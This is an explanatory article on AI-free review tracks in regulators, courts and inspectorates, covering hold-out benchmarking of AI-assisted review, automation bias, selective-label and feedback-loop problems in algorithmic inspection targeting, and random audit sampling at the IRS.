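# AI-Free Review Tracks and Manual Fallback Capacity in Oversight Bodies

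## What AI-free review tracks are and what they are for

An AI-free review track is a defined share of an oversight body's cases, inspections or analyses that staff carry out without artificial intelligence (AI). Oversight bodies are institutions that check the conduct of others, such as regulators, courts, inspectorates and audit offices. A growing number of them use AI-assisted review, in which a person decides after software has selected, summarised, scored or drafted part of the case. The AI-free track runs alongside this work. Its results help the body find the AI's errors, and its staff can carry on if the AI fails or the body stops trusting it.

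### What AI now does in these bodies

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI applications in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). By December 2025 the inventory stood at 225, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Some of these systems help the agency choose which work to take on. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on five of them and had found records of data-quality testing for only one.

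Other oversight bodies use AI in their work or are exploring its use. Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general for the US Department of Veterans Affairs had been using Copilot Chat, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration also uses AI in its inspection work, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that it was exploring agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The agent will cover around 9,000 small firms that report transactions, according to the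 National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026).

These are early adopters. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a 2025 survey of 148 financial supervisors in which 2% reported sustained deployment of generative AI, 16% limited deployment and another 16% pilots. They wrote with a supervisory technology firm, which has some commercial interest in the gap they describe. But if the figures are roughly right, most financial supervisors still have the manual process that an AI-free track would preserve.

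### The worry behind the safeguard

Human reviewers make mistakes too, but different reviewers tend to make different ones, and a colleague or an appeal may reveal them. A single system that handles every file repeats the same mistake in every similar file. If all staff start from its output, the body has no independent reviews to compare it with.

An AI system's mistake may benefit somebody. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, raise the possibility that firms will bury harmful disclosures in boilerplate to fool a regulator's software. A system may also optimise a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two American examples. COMPAS, a tool for the criminal courts, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, and a child-welfare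 tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Because arrest is not the same as offending, and removal is not the same as neglect, an agency's predictions could prove accurate every year while it still missed the harm it exists to find.

Oversight bodies can also lose human control more slowly, without anyone deciding to give it up. Each decision to hand a task to AI may be sensible, but the staff who are supposed to supervise the whole get less and less practice at the work. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, human oversight "quietly depreciates, task by task", and better AI can weaken it because the reviewer has less first-hand command of the work. The article relies on flight-simulator studies and general reasoning and has no measurements from regulators or courts,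 so the size of the effect there remains uncertain.

### Benchmark, fallback and practice

An AI-free track can serve three purposes. It provides a benchmark for measuring how well AI-assisted work performs. It also serves as a fallback, so the body can carry on essential work when the AI cannot or should not be used. Finally, it maintains reviewers' skill, since people who never decide a case unaided eventually lose the ability. People who propose such tracks often want all three, but the three purposes call for different designs.

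A hypothetical regulator handles 100,000 cases a year. It draws 1,000 at random, has people decide them without AI, and runs the AI on the same cases with its output hidden. If the people and the AI disagree on 10% of the sample, the disagreement rate across all 100,000 cases very probably lies between 8% and 12% (the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points). Reviewing 1% of its cases without AI therefore gives the regulator a good benchmark.

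An AI-free track of 1,000 cases a year is a poor fallback for a regulator with 500 reviewers. It occupies only five people, who could not do the work of 500 when the AI system goes down. The track also does little for reviewers' skills. If the regulator spreads the cases evenly, each reviewer decides two a year unaided, and if it gives them all to the same five people, the other 495 get no practice.

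A fallback needs enough trained people to cover the essential work, files they can open and read without the AI, and a rule that puts urgent cases first instead of selecting cases at random. Practice requires regular turns for every reviewer and a deliberate supply of hard and rare cases, which can be old ones with known answers. A large manual unit that takes only the cases the AI cannot handle may be an excellent fallback, but its results are little help in judging the AI, because the two handle different kinds of cases.

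### Engstrom and Ho's "prospective benchmarking"

Engstrom and Ho, who teach law at Stanford, worked out a version of the benchmark in detail. They had helped lead a survey of AI in about 140 US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies, and had found little serious testing of the tools in use. They proposed that an agency adopting an AI decision tool should reserve a hold-out set of randomly chosen cases and keep them away from the AI. Staff would decide these cases by conventional human review, and the agency would compare the outcomes with those of AI-assisted decisions. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers test a model on data that they kept out of its training.

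The comparison is "prospective" because it starts when the tool comes into use. Comparing results retrospectively is much less reliable. For example, the US Social Security Administration had a tool that grouped similar disability claims, and judged it by comparing branches that had volunteered to use it with branches that had refused. The volunteers may have had keener managers, which could also explain a difference in results.

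Engstrom and Ho sketch three ways to apply the scheme. The Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, a system that flags errors in draft decisions on disability claims, for a random set of claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, could require investigators to work a subset of cases from start to finish without its software's risk scores. The Patent and Trademark Office could disable its trademark search system for a random set of applications. Engstrom and Ho think the scheme would be easy to start because each agency already has a manual process that it is moving away from.

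Engstrom and Ho claim four benefits. The most direct is validation. The securities regulator used software to read investment advisers' disclosures, and they knew of no serious attempt to check its flags against an investigator's own reading, particularly of disclosures the software had passed over. A hold-out set would also show whether the "human in the loop" was correcting the machine or merely following it. Second, claimants and firms change their behaviour over time, sometimes to beat the model, and newly decided human cases both reveal the drift and supply data for an update. Third, an agency that cannot inspect a vendor's code can still use benchmarks to hold the vendor to a standard of performance. Finally, the agency keeps people who know how to process a case.

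This last claim is the weakest of the four. It depends on what the authors call a critical mass of reviewers, which random sampling doesn't guarantee. A sample large enough to answer the statistical question may be far too small to provide one.

Engstrom and Ho concede three weaknesses. The first is that staff who have worked with the AI may carry its habits into their unaided reviews, so agreement between those reviews and the AI overstates the AI's reliability. They would put people with long experience from before the AI on the benchmarking team, which works for some years, until those people retire. The second is that a hold-out set denies some cases the benefit of a tool that may well be better. They reply that whether the tool is better is still in doubt, and grant that the objection has most force when the tool has been strongly validated.

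Engstrom and Ho's remaining concern is conflict of interest. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard to find what the AI misses, while reviewers who like the AI may put in less effort or decide as they expect it to decide. They would have reviewers work in teams, which makes it harder to do a review badly on purpose, and they suggest that extra effort may even be welcome because the AI's developers can learn from it. That may be true, but if the hold-out reviewers work harder than anyone normally would, the agency can no longer use their results to compare the AI with ordinary human review.

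In the United States, Congress could require such a scheme, or could tell courts to defer more readily to agencies that had benchmarked their systems well. Courts could hold that decisions resting on an unbenchmarked system are "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which they strike down unreasoned agency action, though plaintiffs would first have to get past the rules that shield many agency choices from review. The President could issue an executive order. Agencies could also act by themselves, but Engstrom and Ho are pessimistic about this because an agency has more reason to advertise an AI success than to look for a failure.

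They don't settle how often to repeat the exercise after the first adoption, how many cases to hold out, how to staff the reviews, or who decides whether to revise or withdraw a tool. The last question matters most for accountability, because a bad result can be ignored if nobody has the authority to switch the tool off.

### Why human approval is a different safeguard

The more common safeguard is to have a person approve, or at least be able to override, what the AI produces. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe some form of this safeguard. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require that human input be "meaningful".

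Green's first criticism is that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People defer to software when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and overrule it when it is right. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have often detained people whose risk scores favored release. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more. Green attributes these failures partly to the fact that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

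Green's second criticism is political: rules that require human approval reassure the public about tools that may not deserve trust, and they shift blame from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who operate it. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

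The evidence is a little less bleak than Green's conclusion. He cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors, and studies in which people did better when they had to commit to a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's. Other findings support his conclusion. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Outsiders can rarely tell from public records which pattern holds in a given agency. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entries for all 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register and found that they systematically obscure the discretion and training of the people who run the systems.

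Reviewers in an AI-free track never see the AI's output. They decide the case themselves, as they were trained to do, and their decisions can count as separate evidence about the AI. Human approval is at least supposed to protect the person in each case, whereas a hold-out set produces a finding about the system as a whole, and somebody has to act on it. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, so when the two processes disagree, the oversight body still has to find out which one was wrong.

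### How strict is "AI-free"?

A body can call its work AI-free even when AI was involved in most of it. The four levels in the table below are an unofficial working scale. Each level adds one exclusion to those of the levels above it.

| Level | New exclusion | What AI may still have done | Errors that come within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI drafting | Summarised the file, chosen the case, processed the data | Faulty reasoning or wording in drafts |
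| 2 | No AI summaries | Chosen the case, processed the data | Omissions and slant in summaries |
| 3 | No AI case selection | Processed the data | Violations in cases the AI would have passed over |
| 4 | No AI-processed data | Nothing inside the body | Mistakes in transcripts, categories and extracted figures |

An inspector who writes the whole finding but works from Copilot's summary of the interviews is at level 1. A tax examiner who reads the whole return unaided is at level 2 if an algorithm picked the return. Engstrom and Ho's securities example would be at level 2 if investigators draw their subset only from firms the software has flagged, and at level 3 if they draw it from all firms.

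Level 4 is the easiest to overlook because the AI's work looks like plain fact to the reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Each set-up matched the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of the questions, but the set-ups disagreed with one another on 24.3%. On 191 questions, all eight agreed with one another and disagreed with the humans. Human coders also make mistakes, and newer models may do better. But an official who reads a table of complaints that an AI has sorted by topic relies on similar choices, even if the official never opens an AI tool.

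Even level 4 covers only the body's own processing. The firms the body supervises may write their filings with AI. Fernández and colleagues cite figures in which 30% of financial institutions claimed to have fully deployed generative AI.

The right level depends on the track's purpose. A benchmark has to exclude AI at the stage under test. A regulator that takes its hold-out cases only from those the AI flagged can learn about false alarms, but it cannot estimate the AI's miss rate, the share of real violations a review fails to find. A fallback for a general outage needs level 4 for essential work, since the summaries and the data processing may stop together. Level 2 is often enough for practice, because reading a full file and writing the finding exercise most of the judgement involved, but staff who choose the cases need level 3.

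## What goes unseen when an algorithm chooses the cases

An inspectorate finds out whether a firm broke the rules only if it inspects the firm. If an algorithm picks the firms, it also determines what the inspectorate will learn, including about the algorithm itself. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could record. The paper's example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

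### What the records leave out

Let I equal 1 if inspectors visited a firm and 0 if they did not. Let V equal 1 if the firm was in violation and 0 if it was not. The records contain V only for firms with I = 1, so any accuracy figure that a vendor computes from them describes only the firms that inspectors visited. The inspectorate wants to know about all firms:

P(V = 1) = P(V = 1 | I = 1) × P(I = 1) + P(V = 1 | I = 0) × P(I = 0)

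Inspection records give the share of firms visited and the violation rate among them, but not the violation rate among firms that nobody visited. Suppose inspectors visited 100 of 1,000 firms and found 10 violations. Anywhere from none to all of the other 900 firms could be in violation, so the overall rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 91%. The miss rate, meaning the share of violating firms that inspectors did not visit, could be anything from 0% to about 99%.

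The extremes are implausible, and the usual way to narrow the range is to assume that unvisited firms resemble visited firms with similar files. This assumption is doubtful because inspectors choose firms partly for reasons they don't write down, such as a rumour or a badly kept yard. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such inputs "intangibles", and statistical adjustment cannot allow for them because they are missing from the data.

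The gap also affects only one kind of disagreement between software and staff. D'Amour once advised a lender that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which was right. When the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record. An inspectorate has the reverse problem. Its past records can test the software's advice to skip a firm that inspectors visited, but not its advice to visit a firm that they skipped, even though finding new targets is a major reason to buy the software.

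D'Amour explains how to calculate this uncertainty, using a result from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which also tests its methods in a trial with a bail judge. If a wrongly approved loan and a wrongly refused loan count as equally bad, the possible difference between the officers' error rate and the software's covers a range twice as wide as the share of cases that officers refused and the software would have approved. If that share is 10%, the range is 20 percentage points wide, which is often more than the hoped-for improvement.

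Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose that judges receive similar mixes of defendants, and that the most lenient judge releases 90% of them while a stricter colleague releases 80%. The court knows what happened to everyone the lenient judge released. The algorithm removes the defendants it rates riskiest from this group until 80% of the lenient judge's caseload remains. An analyst then compares the remaining defendants' failures to appear with those of the people the stricter judge released. This avoids guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. An inspectorate could do something similar with inspectors who visit different shares of similar lists.

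Contraction cannot help with firms that every inspector skips. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes that, for cases experts all treat alike, their shared judgement be added to the training data, provided there is reason to think it reflects expertise. This condition is hard to check in an inspectorate, because a shared habit of ignoring a sector looks the same in the files as shared knowledge that the sector is clean.

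### A loop in two sectors

A hypothetical inspectorate covers 500 warehouses and 500 garages. In each sector 10% of firms break the rules, though nobody knows this. Last year inspectors visited 80 warehouses and 20 garages, and found 8 violators among the warehouses and 2 among the garages. They missed 42 of the 50 violators among the warehouses (84%) and 48 of the 50 among the garages (96%).

The inspectorate now trains a model on the number of violations in each sector. Warehouses account for 80% of them, so the model allots 80 of the next 100 inspections to warehouses. On average, inspectors will again find 8 violations there and 2 in the garages. The totals become 16 and 4, so the warehouses' share is still 80%. An auditor who checks the forecast against the results will find it correct, both this year and the next. The algorithm's choices create a feedback loop by producing the data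 used to justify the same choices again.

An analyst who divides violations by visits gets 10% for both sectors and can see that the forecast was wrong. But with only 20 visits, the garages' true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 32%. The error also returns if developers count firms without a recorded violation as compliant, which is easy to do when the database has a row for every firm. Warehouses then appear to have a violation rate of 1.6% and garages 0.4%.

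A single firm's clean record is ambiguous in the same way. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a firm that may be honest or may cheat when that is to its advantage, and an inspector who may be capable of auditing properly or too overstretched to audit often. Suppose each possibility starts at 50%, a cheating type violates 40% of the time, a capable inspector audits 90% of the time and an overstretched one 10%, and an audit always catches a violator. After one period without a detected violation, the paper's formulas give a 56% chance that the firm is honest and a 54% chance that the inspector is overstretched. The clean record should therefore make an outsider slightly more confident in the firm but slightly less confident in the inspector.

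### When the loop runs away

In the two-sector example, the unequal split persists but doesn't get worse on average. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out when such a split does get worse. The paper is about software that forecasts where crime will occur so that police can decide where to patrol, but its mathematics applies to any organization that goes back to where it last found something.

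The model is an urn of coloured balls. For the inspectorate, 8 red balls stand for the violations in warehouses and 2 black balls for those in garages. Each day an inspector draws a ball, visits a firm in the matching sector and puts the ball back. If the visit turns up a violation, the inspector adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of the share of violations in warehouses and the chance that the next day's visit goes to a warehouse.

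If the two sectors have equal violation rates, the share of visits going to each settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting counts. This long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has the starting numbers of balls as its two parameters. With 8 warehouse balls and 2 garage balls, the average long-run share for warehouses is 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The chance that garages end up with more than half of the visits is about 2%. Running the process longer does not move the split toward equal shares, even though the sectors have the same violation rate.

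Ensign and colleagues show that the area with the higher violation rate eventually gets every visit, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. Each area's colour gains balls in proportion to the number it already has and to the area's violation rate, so the difference compounds. Similarly, if one savings account pays 10% and another pays 11%, the second will eventually hold nearly all the money, whatever the opening balances.

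"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose that garages have the 11% rate and warehouses the 10%, and that the urn starts with 8 red and 2 black balls as before. Without chance fluctuations, the garages would catch up only after about 8.4 million violations in each sector. No inspectorate will get that far, so the old 80–20 split would matter much more in practice than the theoretical limit. The loop runs faster when the rates differ a lot, or when the system discards old records, because new discoveries then make up more of what remains.

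I think the decisive objection to the runaway, for an oversight body, is that an area without visits produces no new data, so the system could not detect a rise in its violation rate. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that each area should get police in proportion to its share of the crime. An inspectorate that wanted only to find as many violations as possible might accept the runaway, because the area that draws the visits does have more of them.

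Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents to the area with the second most, and then to an area chosen at random. They based the "correct" split on estimated drug use, which did not come from police records. The table shows the long-run share of police sent to the area with the most recorded incidents. The percentages for mixed data follow from their formula.

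| Data that the system receives | Busiest area against runner-up | Busiest area against random area |
|---|---|---|
| Split in proportion to estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Police discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and residents' reports, weighted equally | about 60% | about 66% |
| Discoveries after the correction described below | close to 56.7% | close to 61.0% |

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they also come from places where no officer went. Complaints from the public could do the same for an inspectorate. But the calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at its true rate and that police presence doesn't affect how much they report.

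### Counting a discovery by how surprising it was

The correction changes the data but not the forecasting software. When an officer discovers something, the system draws another ball and records the discovery only if the two colours differ, which gives more weight to discoveries in places it seldom selects. An inspectorate that makes 80% of its visits to warehouses would discard about 80% of the violations it finds there and only 20% of those it finds in garages. In the example, this would leave, on average, 1.6 of the 8 warehouse violations and 1.6 of the 2 garage violations.

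Survey statisticians get the same result by dividing each discovery by the chance of the visit that produced it. Eight discoveries divided by 0.8 is 10, and two divided by 0.2 is also 10. This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps every discovery, which matters to a body that finds only ten violations a year. Neither method works if a sector gets no visits, so an inspectorate has to send some inspectors everywhere regardless of the forecast, most simply by drawing a random sample.

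Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that several US police forces used. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, with the software retraining each day on the previous 180 days. Without the correction, its allocations fluctuated wildly and did not converge on the right split. With the correction, they hovered around the right split but were still very noisy.

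The urn model has two areas and one officer, and it records only counts. Its most generous assumption is that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues concede that without this assumption the feedback loop remains and their correction may fail. Inspectors who look harder in some places than in others would violate the assumption, and the correction could not detect this.

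### Oakland's drug arrests

The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, summarised in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. For comparison, they estimated drug use independently of the police, using health-survey data and a synthetic population of the city.

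Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was about equally common throughout Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in a few neighbourhoods. These had "about 200 times more drug-related arrests" than areas outside them, according to a passage quoted by the American Mathematical Society. The Markup (2021) reported that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac simulated police discovering extra crimes in the places the algorithm had picked, its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it kept sending police back to the same streets.

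PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but it also accepts that selective enforcement can bias predictions. Another objection to the study was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study's data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

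A more serious limitation is that no officer in Oakland acted on these predictions, so the simulation shows what the algorithm does with skewed data but not how police would have responded. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and, as The Markup reports, found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts picked the locations. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but doesn't show that either picked the right locations.

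### Chicago's restaurant inspections

In Chicago, the algorithm affects only the order of visits. The city's health department routinely inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most of them twice a year, and since 2015 it has used a model to help schedule the riskiest first. The model, a logistic regression with 16 features, estimates the probability that inspectors will cite at least one critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food at an unsafe temperature.

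The city trained the model on 17,075 inspections and tested it by reordering 1,637 later ones on paper. Businesses with critical violations came up 7.4 days earlier on average, and 69% of them fell in the first half of the schedule, compared with about half in a random order. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) then examined the model from outside, along with records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections that followed complaints.

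The model's most influential feature was which inspector had made the previous visit. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the share of visits that produced a critical citation ranged from 2.4% in the most lenient group to 40.6% in the strictest. In the test, the model placed all 99 businesses last seen by the strictest group among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99, so the feature was useful for predicting citations. But a citation depends on the inspector's strictness as well as the kitchen's condition, and the data cannot separate the two. Recorded outcomes can therefore mislead even where inspectors visit every business.

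Kannan and colleagues also doubted the 7.4-day figure. Rearranging past inspections on paper assumes that a violation found on one day would have been there on another, but they found that temperature violations are more common in warmer months. They then looked at inspections after 2015. If the model was catching problems earlier, complaint inspections should have found fewer violations, but violation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections, perhaps because training had made inspectors stricter or because the mix of restaurants had changed. They concluded that it was unclear whether the model had helped.

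They considered a feedback loop less likely in Chicago because every business still gets its inspection. A loop could still arise if inspectors, who don't see the risk scores, guess that a business near the top of the schedule is under suspicion and judge it more harshly. The comparisons by Ben-Michael and colleagues would then be unreliable too, because they assume that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it.

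Chicago also tried a tool called FINDER, which used data from outside the inspection system to flag restaurants whose visitors later searched Google for symptoms of food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found violations, against 22.7% of routine ones. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, about 69 of which found violations, while the 9,495 routine inspections found violations in about 2,150 cases. A high hit rate may mean only that a tool picks a few obvious cases. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) also uses outside data, combining consumer reviews with past inspection results. Searches and reviews do not depend on where inspectors went, but they have their own biases. In earlier research that Kannan and colleagues cite, people were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than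 from those serving American food.

### The case for algorithmic targeting

The best evidence for targeting by algorithm comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing workplaces differently. Sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many, and sending them where the most injuries were likely would have done nearly as well.

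Selective labels affect this study much less than the Oakland or Chicago work. Random assignment let the researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not inspected. They also measured injuries, which happen whether or not an inspector comes, while violations are recorded only after a visit. In 2024 the same researchers argued in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that OSHA should adopt the approach.

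The doubling is an estimate from past data, not from a trial in which OSHA used the algorithm. An earlier version of the study says the programme targeted dangerous workplaces, so the findings may not carry over to workplaces that never came under suspicion. Injury counts can also mislead. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that selecting by injury rate sends inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones that under-report injuries or have been lucky so far. It proposed a database combining the results of OSHA's 2008 and 2009 inspections with dozens of other facts about each workplace. A model trained on that database would still learn only from workplaces that OSHA had visited.

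That objection applies equally to inspectors who choose by experience. In the two-sector example, people made the original 80–20 split before any model existed. Loan officers and bail judges leave the same gaps in their records. Human choice has the advantage of keeping the differences between inspectors that contraction relies on, which a single model would remove. But software that selects partly by chance can log the probability of each visit, which the correction by Ensign and colleagues needs and human inspectors almost never record.

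## Random samples as a check on algorithmic selection

An inspectorate can estimate the violation rate among the firms an algorithm passed over by inspecting a random sample of them. A large enough sample will resemble the whole group even in characteristics that nobody recorded, so the inspectorate does not have to assume that unvisited firms are like visited ones.

Random selection and AI-free examination are separate safeguards, and a body can adopt either without the other. Suppose an inspectorate randomly samples firms that its selection algorithm cleared, but has an AI system summarise each file. The sample will include violators the algorithm passed over, but inspectors may overlook violations that the summaries leave out. If inspectors instead read files unaided, but only those the algorithm flagged, they will not see the violators it passed over. The inspectorate needs both safeguards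 to measure everything the AI misses. Random sampling alone is least useful when the same model selects cases and summarises them, because the model may miss the same violations in both steps.

### What 300 cases can show

Suppose an algorithm clears 10,000 cases. Staff examine a random sample of 300 by hand and find 6 violations. That is 2% of the sample, so the algorithm missed about 200 violations among the 10,000 cases.

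The uncertainty is large. With six violations in a sample of 300, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74% to 4.3%, or from about 74 to 430 missed violations. If the true rate were 0.74%, a sample of 300 would contain six or more violations only 2.5% of the time. If it were 4.3%, the sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300), gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points either way, or between 42 and 358 missed violations, but it is unreliable when a sample contains only a few violations.

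The miss rate, or the share of all violations that the algorithm cleared, can be much higher than the 2% violation rate among cleared cases, because most cleared cases were innocent to begin with. Suppose the algorithm flagged another 1,000 cases, and staff confirmed violations in 300 of them. With the roughly 200 violations among the cleared cases, there would be about 500 in all, and the algorithm would have missed 40% of them. Allowing for the uncertainty in the sample, the miss rate could be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

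These figures assume that staff recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only 60%, the 6 they found imply about 10 in the sample and 333 in the whole pile. A 60% rate is realistic for some kinds of work. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite a study in which people reviewing legal documents found 59% of the relevant ones on average, with a range of 25% to 80%. If examiners also report violations that aren't there, those false reports would make the estimate too high.

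Staff may also find no violations in the sample. If a share p of the cleared cases are violations, the chance that n random cases include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, that rate is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random cases include no violations, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a clean sample of 300, the rate is probably below 1%, but the 10,000 could still include about 100 violations.

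A limit of 100 violations may be acceptable for late paperwork, but it is too high if each violation could kill someone. The table assumes that 5 of the 10,000 cleared cases contain a severe violation.

| Cases examined | Most violations that could remain in the pile after a clean sample (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample includes at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 | 5% |
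| 300 | about 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 30 | 41% |
| 3,000 | about 8 | 83% |
| 4,500 | about 5 | 95% |

The limits in the last two rows are lower than the rule of three would give, because the sample covers a large share of the cases the algorithm had cleared. To be reasonably sure of catching even one of the five, staff would have to examine almost half of the cleared cases. If conditions stay the same, twelve clean monthly samples of 300 would lower the limit to 3/3,600, or about 0.08%, but a software update or a change in firms' behaviour during the year would undermine that calculation.

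### Drawing more from where the danger is

A regulator can improve these odds with a stratified sample, in which staff divide the cases into groups (strata) and draw at random from each. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cleared cases concern sites that handle explosives, and these include all five severe violations. A simple random draw of 300 cases would include about 30 of these sites. If staff instead draw 150 cases from the explosives sites and 150 from the other 9,000, the chance of finding at least one severe violation rises from 14% to 56%.

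Staff then have to weight what they find. Suppose that 15 of the 150 explosives sites broke the rules, and 1 of the 150 others. The estimated total is 10% of the 1,000 explosives sites, or 100 violations, plus 0.67% of the 9,000 other sites, or 60, which makes 160. Without the weights, applying the rate of 16 out of 300 to all 10,000 sites would give 533. This is the Horvitz–Thompson method again, and it makes the total sensitive to single cases. The one violation among the other sites adds 60 to the estimate, so finding none there would have given 100, and finding two would have given 220.

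Stratified sampling requires advance knowledge of where the danger is likely to be, and staff may use the algorithm's own scores to form the strata. Using those scores doesn't undermine the check as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Random audits at the IRS

The IRS's National Research Program now samples in this way. It replaced a series of random audits that the agency cancelled in the 1990s. It supplies much of the data for estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The first sample, for tax year 2001, had about 45,000 returns, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). From 2006 to 2015 the annual sample ranged from 12,500 to 14,200 returns. It fell sharply in 2016 because the IRS lacked resources, and IRS officials told GAO they expected it to stay at 4,000.

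The IRS used to group returns by features such as reported income, self-employment and tax credit claims, then draw at random from each group. It now also uses AI models to score each return for the risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. For one sample of 1,500 returns, it divides returns into subgroups by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance, and draws at random from each. For a second sample of 2,500, it picks returns more likely to lead to a large tax change. Examiners from the Small Business/Self-Employed division carry out the audits.

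The IRS therefore draws its own sample, and its own staff examine it. The program does not bar AI from selection, and GAO describes no rule that keeps it out of the audits. The first sample still works as a check on selection despite AI scoring, because every return has a chance of an audit, including those the models score as low-risk. The second sample can't serve as that check alone, because it concentrates on returns the models score as high-risk.

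Random audits have produced findings that targeted audits could not. In the 2014–2016 estimates, people misreported about 1% of income that employers and other third parties report in detail to the IRS, and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. An estimated 1.9 million taxpayers had reported a loss or no income, and audits moved about 37% of them into a higher income group. A selection algorithm that treated reported income as accurate would have put that 37% in the wrong income group.

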